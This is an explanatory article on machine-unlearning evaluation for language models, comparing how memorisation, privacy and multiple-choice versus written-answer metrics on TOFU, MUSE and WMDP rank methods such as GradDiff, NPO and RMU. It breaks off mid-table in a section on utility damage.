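# Do unlearning metrics and benchmarks agree on which methods work?

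## What are unlearning methods ranked by?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. People want it for privacy (European law gives individuals a right to have personal data erased), for copyright, and for safety, where the hope is that a model without hazardous knowledge cannot help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A developer could retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data, but for a large language model this is too expensive to do on request. Researchers have therefore proposed many cheaper methods that alter the trained model, and they need a way to tell which ones work.

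A few terms recur. The forget set is the data or knowledge that the model should lose, and the retain set is what it should keep. The original model is the model before unlearning. The retain model is a reference model trained without the forget set, and it serves as the standard for success. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the goal as a distance between output distributions:

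$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ is the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set, and $p_u$ is the distribution that the unlearning method should reach, starting from the original model. The formula does not specify the distance $D$, which causes much of the trouble with ranking methods. Each forgetting score below is in effect one choice of $D$, or a proxy that is easier to compute.

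### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

A benchmark supplies a forget set, a retain set, test questions and usually the scores. Many papers rely on the same few benchmarks. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

For *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs because a looser prompt had produced authors who were too similar. Pretrained models can't know these invented people, so the researchers first fine-tune a model on the pairs. This raised Llama-2-7B's overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98. An unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The retain model is easy to make by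 fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining authors. To check what else the method damages, testers use questions about the remaining fictitious authors, 100 questions about real authors and 117 about world facts (counts from *Distribution Preference Optimization*, 2025).

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text instead of invented biographies. Half of the benchmark uses BBC articles published after August 2023, and the other half uses the Harry Potter books. Lee, Huang and colleagues also teach the material first, and they chose base models that had not seen it. Llama-2 7B was released before the articles were published, and ICLM-7B's pretraining data do not contain the novels. They fine-tune one copy of the base model on both the forget and retain sets and another on the retain set alone, so MUSE also has a retain model. In the news half, the retain set is more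 news. In the book half, it consists of fan-wiki pages about Harry Potter, so a method has to remove the novels but keep the facts about them from those pages. The privacy test uses a third set of articles that neither model sees in training.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge, much of which is already in ordinary pretraining data, so the unlearning method can be applied to an off-the-shelf model without first teaching it anything. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had academics and technical consultants write four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous facts, because publishing those facts would defeat the purpose. An early version of the paper reports 4,157 questions. The set in current use has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks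 down as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Forgetting is usually measured by accuracy on the WMDP questions, where random guessing gets 25%, and retained knowledge by accuracy on MMLU, a general exam of roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. In one run on Zephyr-7B, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that cybersecurity accuracy fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

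WMDP has no retain model. Making one would require pretraining the model again with the hazardous material filtered out, and Thaker and colleagues point out that outsiders often lack the training data and money to do this. Scores that need a retain model are therefore currently unavailable on WMDP, which affects how far results on TOFU and MUSE extend to hazardous knowledge.

It also leaves the target score unclear. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a hand check of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, which found that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. The study's model, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58% accuracy. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128, or about 30%. The same calculation with Zephyr-7B's starting accuracy of 43.10% gives about 28%, slightly above the 26.47% in the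 run just described. That difference is too small to mean much with a sample of 128, but the calculation shows that a score near 25% may be lower than perfect forgetting would produce.

### Scores for memorisation

TOFU and MUSE offer many more scores to choose from. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brings the three benchmarks into one software framework, with shared definitions for most of the scores. It sorts the scores into memorisation metrics (whether the model still produces the forget-set answers or rates them as more likely than alternatives), privacy metrics (whether an observer can tell that the forget set was in the training data) and utility metrics (whether the model keeps its other abilities).

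In the formulas below, $x$ is a question and $y$ is its correct answer, which is $|y|$ tokens long. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens that the model gets right when it predicts each one from the question and the correct tokens before it:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_k = y_k]$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the model's top choice for token $k$. A model that predicts 9 tokens of a 10-token answer correctly scores 0.9.

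Extraction strength depends on how much of the answer a tester has to supply before the model finishes the rest word for word:

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{|y|}$$

where $k^*$ is the smallest number of opening tokens that is enough. If 3 tokens out of 10 will do, the score is 0.7. The two formulas can come apart on a single answer. Suppose the model's one mistake in 10 tokens is the last token. Exact memorisation is still 0.9, but no prefix short of the full answer lets the model finish correctly, so extraction strength is 0. If the one mistake is the first token, both scores are 0.9.

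Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted so that long answers do not lose out merely for being long:

$$P(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36 and the score is its square root, 0.6. Researchers often compute this score on a paraphrase of the answer, since fine-tuning can inflate the probability of a particular wording.

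ROUGE is a family of scores for the overlap between two texts. The variant in TOFU, ROUGE-L recall, takes the longest run of words that the model's answer shares with the correct one in the same order (gaps allowed) and divides by the length of the correct answer:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}(\hat{y}, y)}{|y|}$$

One of TOFU's correct answers is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" matches 8 of the 10 words and scores 0.8, even though it gets the only fact in the sentence wrong. Dorna and colleagues warn about this problem on TOFU, whose answers are wordy. MUSE's answers are short, so the problem is smaller there.

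MUSE's two memorisation scores are averages of ROUGE. For verbatim memorisation, the tester gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and compares its continuation with the real one. For knowledge memorisation, the tester compares the model's answers to questions about the text with the correct answers. On the news corpus, Lee and colleagues measured knowledge memorisation of 63.9 for the original model and 33.1 for the retain model, which was not trained on the articles. A model can guess some answers, and some overlap is just shared phrasing, so zero is the wrong target. A method that reaches zero has over-unlearned, meaning that it scores below the retain model.

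### Truth ratio and the privacy scores

The truth ratio compares the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers and to a right one. For each question, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the correct answer and write five false ones on the same template. Their formula is $w/r$, where $r$ is the length-adjusted probability of the paraphrase and $w$ is the average for the five false answers, so a higher value on the forget set means more forgetting.

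Two versions of this ratio are now in use under one name, and Dorna and colleagues set them side by side:

$$\text{knowledge version} = \frac{r}{r+w} \qquad\qquad \text{privacy version} = \min\left(\frac{r}{w}, \frac{w}{r}\right)$$

For a model with $r = 0.3$ and $w = 0.1$, the knowledge version is 0.75, which indicates that the model still favours the truth, and the privacy version is 0.33. If unlearning swaps the two values, the model now prefers falsehoods. The knowledge version drops to 0.25, so the method looks successful. The privacy version stays at 0.33, because a strong preference in either direction is unusual in a model that never saw the material, and an observer could notice it. If a study reports "truth ratio" without the formula, readers can't tell which version it measured.

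TOFU's main score for forgetting, forget quality, is based on the truth ratio. The tester computes the ratio on every forget-set question for the unlearned model and the retain model, then runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the p-value. When Maini and colleagues compared a retain model with a model fine-tuned on everything, it was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, a clear difference. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. That is a slightly odd use of a p-value, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the test detects differences more easily with 400 questions than with 40.

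Membership inference is a more direct test of privacy. The attacker tries to work out from the model's behaviour whether a given passage was in its training data. The simplest attack relies on loss, which is low when the model finds a text unsurprising, as it usually does with text that it trained on. Lee and colleagues use a refinement called Min-K% Prob, based on the tokens that the model finds least likely, and summarise the attack with an AUC. In their convention the AUC is the chance that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a random passage it never saw. For a retain model this should be about 0.5. Their privacy leakage score is the relative difference:

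$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}}$$

If the retain model's AUC is 0.5 and the unlearned model's is 0.8, the score is +60%. The forget set then looks less familiar to the unlearned model than to the retain model, which means the method has over-unlearned. A negative score means that traces of the training remain. On the news corpus, the original model scored −99.8%. Two variants of the unlearning method NPO, which differed only in how they protected the retain set, scored +105.8% and −95.8%. Both are far outside the ±5% band that Lee and colleagues count as success.

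Such attacks need fresh text of the same kind as the forget set. TOFU did not originally have any, so Dorna and colleagues generated more fictitious authors with the original prompts. They ran four attacks and scored each by how closely the unlearned model's result matched the retain model's.

### Model Utility

To measure what survives, Maini and colleagues compute answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio on each of three question sets: the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and world facts. This gives nine numbers $m_1, \dots, m_9$ between zero and one, and TOFU's Model Utility is their harmonic mean:

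$$\text{MU} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/m_i}$$

The harmonic mean is pulled toward its lowest inputs. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the Model Utility is 0.48, so a method that ruins one ability scores much lower even if the other eight are intact. *TULIP* (2026) uses the same name for a different formula, the plain average of ROUGE-L recall on the three sets, which can stay high where TOFU's Model Utility would fall sharply.

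### The methods that recur

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by changing the model's weights to raise the loss on the forget set. If it runs for too long, it tends to severely damage the model. Most of the eight methods that Dorna and colleagues compare are meant to make the model forget without this damage.

- GradDiff performs gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set at the same time.
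- NPO (negative preference optimisation) lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the original model, with a push that weakens as the probability falls, so the model degrades much more slowly than under gradient ascent.
- SimNPO keeps the shape of NPO but drops the comparison with the original model, and adjusts for the length of the answer.
- IdkNLL trains the model, in the ordinary way, to reply "I don't know" or something similar to forget-set questions.
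- IdkDPO has the same aim but trains on pairs, raising the refusal and lowering the old answer together.
- AltPO also trains on pairs, with a plausible false answer, written by the model itself, in place of the refusal.
- RMU, which comes from the WMDP paper (an early version calls it CUT), scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text by pushing them towards a random vector, and holds the activations on retain-set text where they were.
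- UNDIAL makes a copy of the model's own predictions with the forget-set token marked down, and trains the model to match the copy.

Ren and colleagues group unlearning methods by what they are meant to do. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove the knowledge, while refusal training and RMU are meant to keep it from showing in the output. They say that many removal methods may only suppress the knowledge in practice. A score based only on output does not always show whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed.

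### Comparing two rankings

Two scores often put the same methods in different orders, and Spearman's rank correlation is the usual way to express how different. Rank the methods by each score, take the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ methods. The result is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose extraction strength ranks four methods A, B, C, D, and a privacy score ranks them B, A, D, C. Every method has moved one place, the squared differences add up to 4, and $\rho$ is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Suppose instead that the privacy score keeps B, C and D in order but sends A from first place to last. The differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 12, and $\rho$ is −0.2. Three of the four methods are still in the same order relative to each other, and the correlation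 has turned negative.

With eight methods a single method matters less, but the estimate is still rough. The privacy scores that Dorna and colleagues report for TOFU are a good illustration:

| Method | Privacy score |
|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.50 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 |
| IdkNLL | 0.17 |
| AltPO | 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.06 |
| IdkDPO | 0.06 |
| GradDiff | 0.003 |

Three methods tie at 0.06 when scores are rounded to two decimals. By convention, all three get the average rank, 6, but another decimal place could put them in any of six orders. The choice of order can move $\rho$ by about 0.1 if the other score puts these methods in neighbouring places, and by about 0.33 if it puts one of them first and another last. Ranks also discard the size of a gap, so the 0.02 between RMU and UNDIAL counts as much as the 0.31 between UNDIAL and IdkNLL, though a second training run might well reverse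 RMU and UNDIAL.

The tied methods are also similar in design. AltPO and IdkDPO train on preference pairs, and NPO uses the same kind of objective with only the negative half. If that similarity explains their tied scores, the eight methods provide less information than eight independent ones would.

Rankings of a few methods can also agree by chance. Two unrelated orderings of four methods match perfectly one time in 24. With eight methods, unrelated orderings give a $\rho$ above 0.74 or below −0.74 about one time in 20. If a study finds $\rho$ = 0.5 across eight methods, the usual approximate 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, or from mild disagreement to nearly identical rankings.

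## Do forgetting metrics put methods in the same order?

Dorna and colleagues ran all eight methods listed above on TOFU, using the same small base model (Llama-3.2-1B), and scored each for memorisation and for privacy. The two scores put the methods in nearly opposite orders.

Dorna and colleagues build the memorisation score from the four memorisation metrics that did best in their own test of metrics: extraction strength, exact memorisation, the probability of a paraphrased answer, and the knowledge version of the truth ratio. They subtract each metric from 1, so that a higher score means less remaining knowledge, and take the harmonic mean. The privacy score is the harmonic mean of scores from four membership-inference attacks. One attack uses the loss, another divides the loss by the compressed length of the text, and the other two are Min-K% Prob and a standardised variant of it. The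 retain model is the standard for all four scores, so it scores 1.00.

Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 tuning trials per method, though the settings they list come to 20 for GradDiff and IdkNLL, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for the rest. For each method, they picked the configuration with the best harmonic mean of memorisation and utility. They left out privacy because a developer would normally have no retain model to compute it with.

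| Method | Memorisation score (rank) | Privacy score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 (1) | 0.003 (8) |
| AltPO | 0.63 (2) | 0.06 (6) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 (3) | 0.06 (6) |
| NPO | 0.52 (4) | 0.06 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 (5) | 0.50 (2) |
| SimNPO | 0.32 (6) | 0.63 (1) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 (7) | 0.48 (3) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 (8) | 0.17 (4) |
| *Retain model* | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| *Original model* | 0.00 | 0.10 |

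GradDiff is first on memorisation and last on privacy, while SimNPO is sixth on memorisation and first on privacy. The paper reports no correlation between the columns, but the ranks are enough to calculate one. The squared rank differences, from GradDiff down to IdkNLL, are 49, 16, 9, 4, 9, 25, 16 and 16. They add up to 144, so the formula from the previous section gives 1 − 864/504, or −0.71. That formula is exact only when there are no ties, and here three methods tie. The ordinary correlation between the ranks, which handles ties properly, is −0.76. Breaking the tie in different ways gives values between −0.69 and −0.79.

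### Two different targets

The memorisation score keeps rising as the model loses knowledge. The privacy score rises only until the model behaves like the retain model, and then it falls. Dorna and colleagues describe this second score in words. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use the same four attacks and print a formula, which they adapted from MUSE's privacy leakage score:

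$$s = 1 - \min\left(\frac{|\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}|}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose the retain model's AUC is 0.5. Unlearned models with AUCs of 0.05 and 0.95 are both 0.45 away, which is 90% of 0.5, so both score 0.1. In one model the forget set looks far too familiar, and in the other it looks far too strange. The formula treats these errors as equally bad because an observer could notice either one.

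This explains why AltPO, IdkDPO, NPO and GradDiff all score lower for privacy in the table than the original model, which gets 0.10 without any unlearning. By this measure, applying any of these four methods in the chosen configuration was worse than leaving the model alone.

The retain model's memorisation score is only 0.31, even though it never saw the forgotten authors. The score is the harmonic mean of four metrics, each subtracted from 1, and a harmonic mean cannot be lower than its lowest input. At least one of the metrics must therefore be 0.69 or higher for this model. Exact memorisation is the most likely one, since the retain model learned TOFU's stock phrasing from the other authors.

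GradDiff's 0.97 is much less impressive next to that figure. Four numbers between 0 and 1 can have a harmonic mean of 0.97 only if none is below about 0.89. Exact memorisation must therefore be 0.11 or less, so the model predicts at most about one token in nine correctly, including the stock phrasing. The truth ratio must also be 0.11 or less, whereas a model that assigned equal probability to true and false answers would score 0.5. This is fairly extreme over-unlearning. GradDiff has removed the facts about the authors, or at least hidden them, but it has also made the model assign low probability to ordinary sentences that would be plausible without any knowledge of the authors.

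Dorna and colleagues explain the poor privacy scores the same way. They say GradDiff forgets too aggressively and IdkNLL forgets too little, and they recommend stopping unlearning once the model is back to its "default" state.

Six of the eight methods score above 0.31 on memorisation. Above that level, more forgetting takes a model further from the retain model, so a higher memorisation score should come with a lower privacy score. Among those six, the privacy order is exactly the reverse of the memorisation order, apart from the tie. For UNDIAL and IdkNLL, which are below 0.31, the two scores rise together. If all eight had scored below 0.31, the correlation would probably have been positive. So its sign depends on how strongly the researchers applied the methods as well as on what the metrics measure.

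### Ranking by distance from the retain model

If the different targets cause the disagreement, it should shrink when both scores have the same target. Ranking the methods by how far their memorisation score is from 0.31, with the closest first, gives SimNPO (0.01 away), UNDIAL (0.04), RMU (0.16), NPO (0.21), IdkNLL (0.23), IdkDPO (0.25), AltPO (0.32) and GradDiff (0.66). The correlation with the privacy order is now about +0.90, ranging from 0.81 to 0.95 depending on how the tie is broken.

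The result does not depend much on the exact target. A second retain model, trained with a different random seed, might score slightly above or below 0.31, but any target between 0.29 and 0.33 gives a correlation of at least 0.85. It also survives some changes to the list of methods:

| Methods included | Raw memorisation score vs privacy | Distance from 0.31 vs privacy |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | −0.76 | +0.90 |
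| Without GradDiff | −0.63 | +0.85 |
| IdkDPO standing in for AltPO, IdkDPO and NPO | −0.49 | +0.94 |

In the last row, the three preference-based methods count as one. This makes the negative correlation much weaker, but the positive one remains.

Distance from the retain model doesn't fully explain the privacy scores. RMU and NPO have similar memorisation scores, 0.47 and 0.52, but RMU gets 0.50 for privacy and NPO gets 0.06. The harmonic mean may cause part of that gap. If a method scored 0.9 on three attacks and 0.016 on the fourth, its combined score would be about 0.06, so NPO could be doing badly on just one attack. There is also slight evidence that undershooting the target lowers the privacy score less than overshooting it. IdkNLL is 0.23 below the target and scores 0.17 for privacy, while NPO is 0.21 above it and scores 0.06.

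The +0.90 supports only the claim that most of the disagreement in this table comes from the choice of target. It does not validate either metric, because once the memorisation score is turned into a distance, both scores measure closeness to the same retain model, so some agreement is expected. The calculation was also prompted by the pattern in the table, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

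Eight methods are also too few to estimate either correlation precisely. The usual approximate 95% interval is about −0.95 to −0.12 for −0.76, and about 0.53 to 0.98 for +0.90. Both intervals assume that the methods are independent, and they are not. All the numbers come from one small model, one set of invented authors and one chosen configuration per method.

### Tuning can change the privacy order

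The choice of configuration matters a lot here because the tuning rule that Dorna and colleagues used favours over-unlearning. Under that rule, the retain model would score about 0.47 (from 0.31 for memorisation and 0.99 for utility), while GradDiff scores about 0.87. Maximising this score therefore means choosing a configuration that forgets more over one that behaves like the retain model.

Lee, Kim and Jo tested the same eight methods on TOFU with a Llama-3.2-1B model, but they included privacy in the score that they used to choose configurations. Their privacy scores look very different:

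| Method | Privacy left out of tuning (Dorna's table) | Privacy included in tuning (Lee, Kim and Jo's table) |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| IdkNLL | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| AltPO | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| IdkDPO | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.003 | 0.79 |

AltPO goes from near the bottom to the top, and GradDiff goes from almost zero to 0.79. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.34, even though they share the same methods, benchmark, base model and attacks. This fits the over-unlearning account fairly well, since a method that can overshoot the retain model can often be stopped closer to it. Dorna's table tests GradDiff tuned for maximum forgetting, so it doesn't show that GradDiff is bad for privacy in general.

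Tuning can't explain all the differences between the two studies, because UNDIAL and IdkNLL scored worse in Lee, Kim and Jo's. Their rule would have preferred an UNDIAL configuration with a privacy score near 0.48 to one at 0.09, if they had found one with similar scores otherwise. But they searched a different set of configurations. Dorna and colleagues tried three settings for how strongly UNDIAL marks down the forget-set token, while Lee, Kim and Jo kept this fixed. Every IdkNLL configuration they tried scored about zero on all four attacks, so the 0.17 in the other study must come from another difference in training or scoring. Lee, Kim and Jo's table doesn't list memorisation scores by method, so the retain-distance calculation can't be repeated on it.

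### Do other studies fit this account?

Published studies rarely report how memorisation and privacy scores correlate across methods, but some include tables from which readers can calculate the correlation. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for models that handle both images and text, using MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark that covers personal information. Their "Forget Quality" score combines eight measures, including accuracy, ROUGE and the truth ratio, and differs from TOFU's score of the same name. As in Dorna's study, they tuned the methods for forgetting and utility, but not for membership inference.

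In Chen and colleagues' table, the correlation between Forget Quality and the membership-inference score is about −0.71 across the ten methods. Ranking the methods by how close their Forget Quality is to the retain model's value, 0.696, changes the correlation to about +0.72. This resembles the TOFU result but is weaker evidence, because the original model's Forget Quality is almost the same as the retain model's, at 0.687, and ranking by closeness to the original model gives about +0.71. Methods may do well on membership inference when they approach the retain model or when they barely change the original, and the data fit both explanations equally well. On TOFU, the original model's privacy score of 0.10 rules out the second explanation. It remains possible here because the original model scores 0.812 on membership inference and the retain model scores 0.799.

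In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's privacy leakage for six methods on a Llama-3.2-3B model. Both metrics compare the unlearned model with the retain model, so a method that over-unlearns should score worse on both. Four of the methods (NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU) change the model's weights. The other two change only the prompt. SPUL adds learned vectors to it, and ICUL adds worked examples that include a wrong answer to the forget-set question.

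When methods are ranked by how close their privacy leakage is to zero, the ranking's correlation with forget quality is about +0.41 when models have to forget 1% of the data, +0.43 at 5% and +0.66 at 10%. All three correlations are positive, as the account predicts, but with six methods even +0.66 is compatible with no relationship.

Ranking methods by distance from zero also hides the direction of the error. At 1%, NPO scores +29.43 (over-unlearned) and RMU scores −29.93 (traces of training remain), so they rank close together even though they need opposite corrections.

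Metrics that share a target can also disagree. At 10%, AltPO has the best forget quality of the six (0.994) and SPUL has the worst (0.001), yet their leakage scores are −12.31 and +12.93, again about equally far from zero. Over-unlearning can't explain this disagreement, since both scores penalise it. Apparently, a model can closely match the retain model's preference between true and false answers without closely matching its familiarity with the text.

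Scores that measure the same kind of thing agree much more closely. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares three ways of detecting leaked answers: matching keywords, measuring similarity in meaning, and asking another language model to judge. The correlations between them all exceed 0.99. Gupta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.924 between a language-model judge and ROUGE-L across 1,280 answers to adversarial prompts. The judge gave 27 of those answers a high leakage score despite little word overlap.

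These are Pearson correlations, not rank correlations, and Gupta and colleagues computed theirs across individual answers. Two scores can agree on most answers and still rank two similar methods differently. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a case in which ROUGE-L ranks two unlearned models in the wrong order because the answer from the model that has forgotten less shares fewer words with the reference answer.

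### When there is no retain model

All of this depends on having a retain model, which is rare outside research. *FIT to Forget* (2026) points out that only TOFU and MUSE release one. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* makes the more basic objection that a developer who had a retain model could use it instead of unlearning.

The over-unlearning explanation is largely untested for hazardous knowledge because WMDP has no retain model. Accuracy well below chance would still be a warning sign of over-unlearning.

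The right target may also be different for dangerous knowledge. When someone wants their personal data erased, a model that behaves strangely around their name could reveal that the data was once in the training set. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making a weapon has less reason to worry about an observer noticing that the knowledge is missing. A ranking that rewards ever less knowledge may be closer to what that developer wants, as long as the model keeps its other abilities and the knowledge is really gone.

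## Do multiple-choice and written-answer tests agree about hazardous knowledge?

On WMDP, researchers usually measure both forgetting and utility with multiple-choice questions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested twelve methods with both multiple-choice and written-answer questions. The two formats seem to rank families of methods similarly on forgetting, though some individual methods change rank. They disagree more about damage to other abilities, which multiple-choice scores can badly understate.

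Fan and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biosecurity text as the forget set and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set. They sort the methods into three families:

- Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. They include GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, plus NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM, two variants meant to keep the forgetting in place if someone later changes the weights.
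- Representation misalignment methods scramble the model's internal activations. RMU is the best known. RR turns the activations away from their original direction instead of towards a random vector, while RMU+LAT and TAR add training against simulated attacks.
- Rejection-based methods train the model to decline. DPO here is much the same as IdkDPO above. IDK+AP adds a term that protects normal answers on the retain set, and ELM trains the model to imitate its own output when prompted to write as a novice.

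### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

The multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model rates highest. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) defines it, for $N$ questions $x_i$ with correct options $y_i$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{c \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(c \mid x_i) = y_i\right]$$

A multiple-choice test records whichever letter the model finds most probable, even if all four are very unlikely. If a damaged model gives D a probability of 0.0004, the other three letters 0.0003 each, and nearly all the rest to a meaningless token, the test still records D. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the correct option is B and the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both choose D, so they look equally successful at unlearning. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeats "@nate" and the RMU model writes "it is not the way it is added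 by someone".

To score written answers, Fan and colleagues first show the model two examples of the expected format, so that it doesn't fail for answering in the wrong style. A second model, trained to detect whether one text implies another, then checks whether each response implies the correct answer. The entailment score is the share of responses that do, so a lower score on the forget set indicates more forgetting. If the correct answer is "a bacterium", the response "a soil bacterium" counts, but "a microbe" does not, because not every microbe is a bacterium.

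The choice of judge hardly affects the ranking. Fan and colleagues repeated the scoring with a larger judge of the same kind and with GPT-4o-mini. All three judges ranked the twelve methods in the same order, except that NPO and GradDiff tied under two of them.

### The order for forgetting

Fan and colleagues report entailment scores for all twelve methods but show most multiple-choice accuracies only in a chart, so the third column below gives the rough order of the method families as described in their text.

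| Method | Family | Family's place on multiple choice | Entailment score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Divergence | First | 0.00 (joint 1) |
| NPO+SAM | Divergence | First | 0.00 (joint 1) |
| NPO+IRM | Divergence | First | 0.00 (joint 1) |
| TAR | Representation | Second | 0.00 (joint 1) |
| NPO | Divergence | First | 0.02 (5) |
| GradDiff | Divergence | First | 0.03 (6) |
| IDK+AP | Rejection | Last | 0.07 (7) |
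| RMU | Representation | Second | 0.16 (8) |
| RR | Representation | Second | 0.18 (9) |
| RMU+LAT | Representation | Second | 0.21 (10) |
| DPO | Rejection | Last | 0.24 (11) |
| ELM | Rejection | Last | 0.38 (12) |
| *Original model* | | | 0.70 |

The three families rank in the same order as on multiple choice, with average entailment scores of 0.01 for the divergence-driven family, 0.14 for representation misalignment and 0.23 for the rejection-based family. These averages aren't enough to calculate a rank correlation across the twelve methods. If the three rejection-based methods take the last three places on multiple choice, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.94, depending on the order of the other nine. The upper part of that range is more plausible because the divergence-driven methods generally do best in both formats.

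IDK+AP belongs to the rejection-based family, which ranks last on multiple choice, but it beats RMU, RR and RMU+LAT on written answers. This is probably because IDK+AP trains the model to refuse, and the standard WMDP test has no option for refusing. The tester has to record a letter, which can reveal knowledge that the model would not have written down. Fan and colleagues call DPO the best rejection-based method on written answers, but their table shows IDK+AP doing better, with a score of 0.07 against 0.24 for DPO and confidence intervals far apart.

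NPO and RMU show the reverse pattern, tying on multiple choice but differing on written answers. Their multiple-choice accuracies are 0.28 and 0.27, a difference within the 95% margin of about 2.4 percentage points either way for a score near chance on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Their entailment scores, 0.02 and 0.16, are well outside each other's margins. Fan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. NPO had lowered the logits of all four answer letters to similar values, far below those of the meaningless tokens the model went on to write. RMU had left the logits closer to the original model's and mainly changed the order of the four letters.

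### Does a lower written score mean less knowledge?

Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests can overstate forgetting. Whether RMU's score of 0.16 supports this depends on what a model with no hazardous knowledge would score. They call the written test open question answering, but the question in their printed example includes the four options, and the original model answers "B. Re-creating dangerous pathogens". If every question includes its options, a model that wrote coherently but knew nothing could score about 0.25 by copying one at random.

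The original model's scores fit this reading. It scores 0.70 on written answers, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) reports its multiple-choice accuracy on the biology questions as 0.67. The gap would probably be larger if the model had to produce the written answers unaided.

On that reading, eleven of the twelve methods score below guessing, and only ELM's 0.38 clearly indicates remaining knowledge. The others' low scores would come partly from refusals and broken text. If the options were hidden, the guessing level would be close to zero, and RMU's 0.16 would look more like remaining knowledge. Either way, gibberish scores zero however much the model still knows, so the near-zero scores of the divergence-driven methods can't show that the knowledge is gone.

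Adding a refusal option to the multiple-choice test also separates NPO from RMU. *Leak@k* (2025) reports a version of the biology test with "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth choice. The original model picked it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. This version compares the probabilities of the options' full text rather than their letters. NPO training makes biosecurity text less probable, so the refusal may score highest just because it is the only option without any. *Leak@k* counts the result as effective removal but notes that the NPO model often writes gibberish. Fan and colleagues treat similar output as a sign of over-forgetting.

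Part of the problem is the questions themselves, whatever the answer format. *SHRED* (2026) reports that at least one long keyword from the correct answer appears in WMDP's forget corpus, the text that methods train on, for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of these matches were coincidences. A method that removed only what the corpus contains would leave many cybersecurity answers intact. To lower the score to 25%, the level expected from guessing, a method probably has to damage knowledge well outside the corpus, so the score may favour less selective methods.

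### Damage to other abilities

For utility, Fan and colleagues used three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA) and two in which the model writes its answer: GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. Their printed figures allow a direct comparison of NPO and RMU:

| Test | Base model | Format | NPO | RMU |
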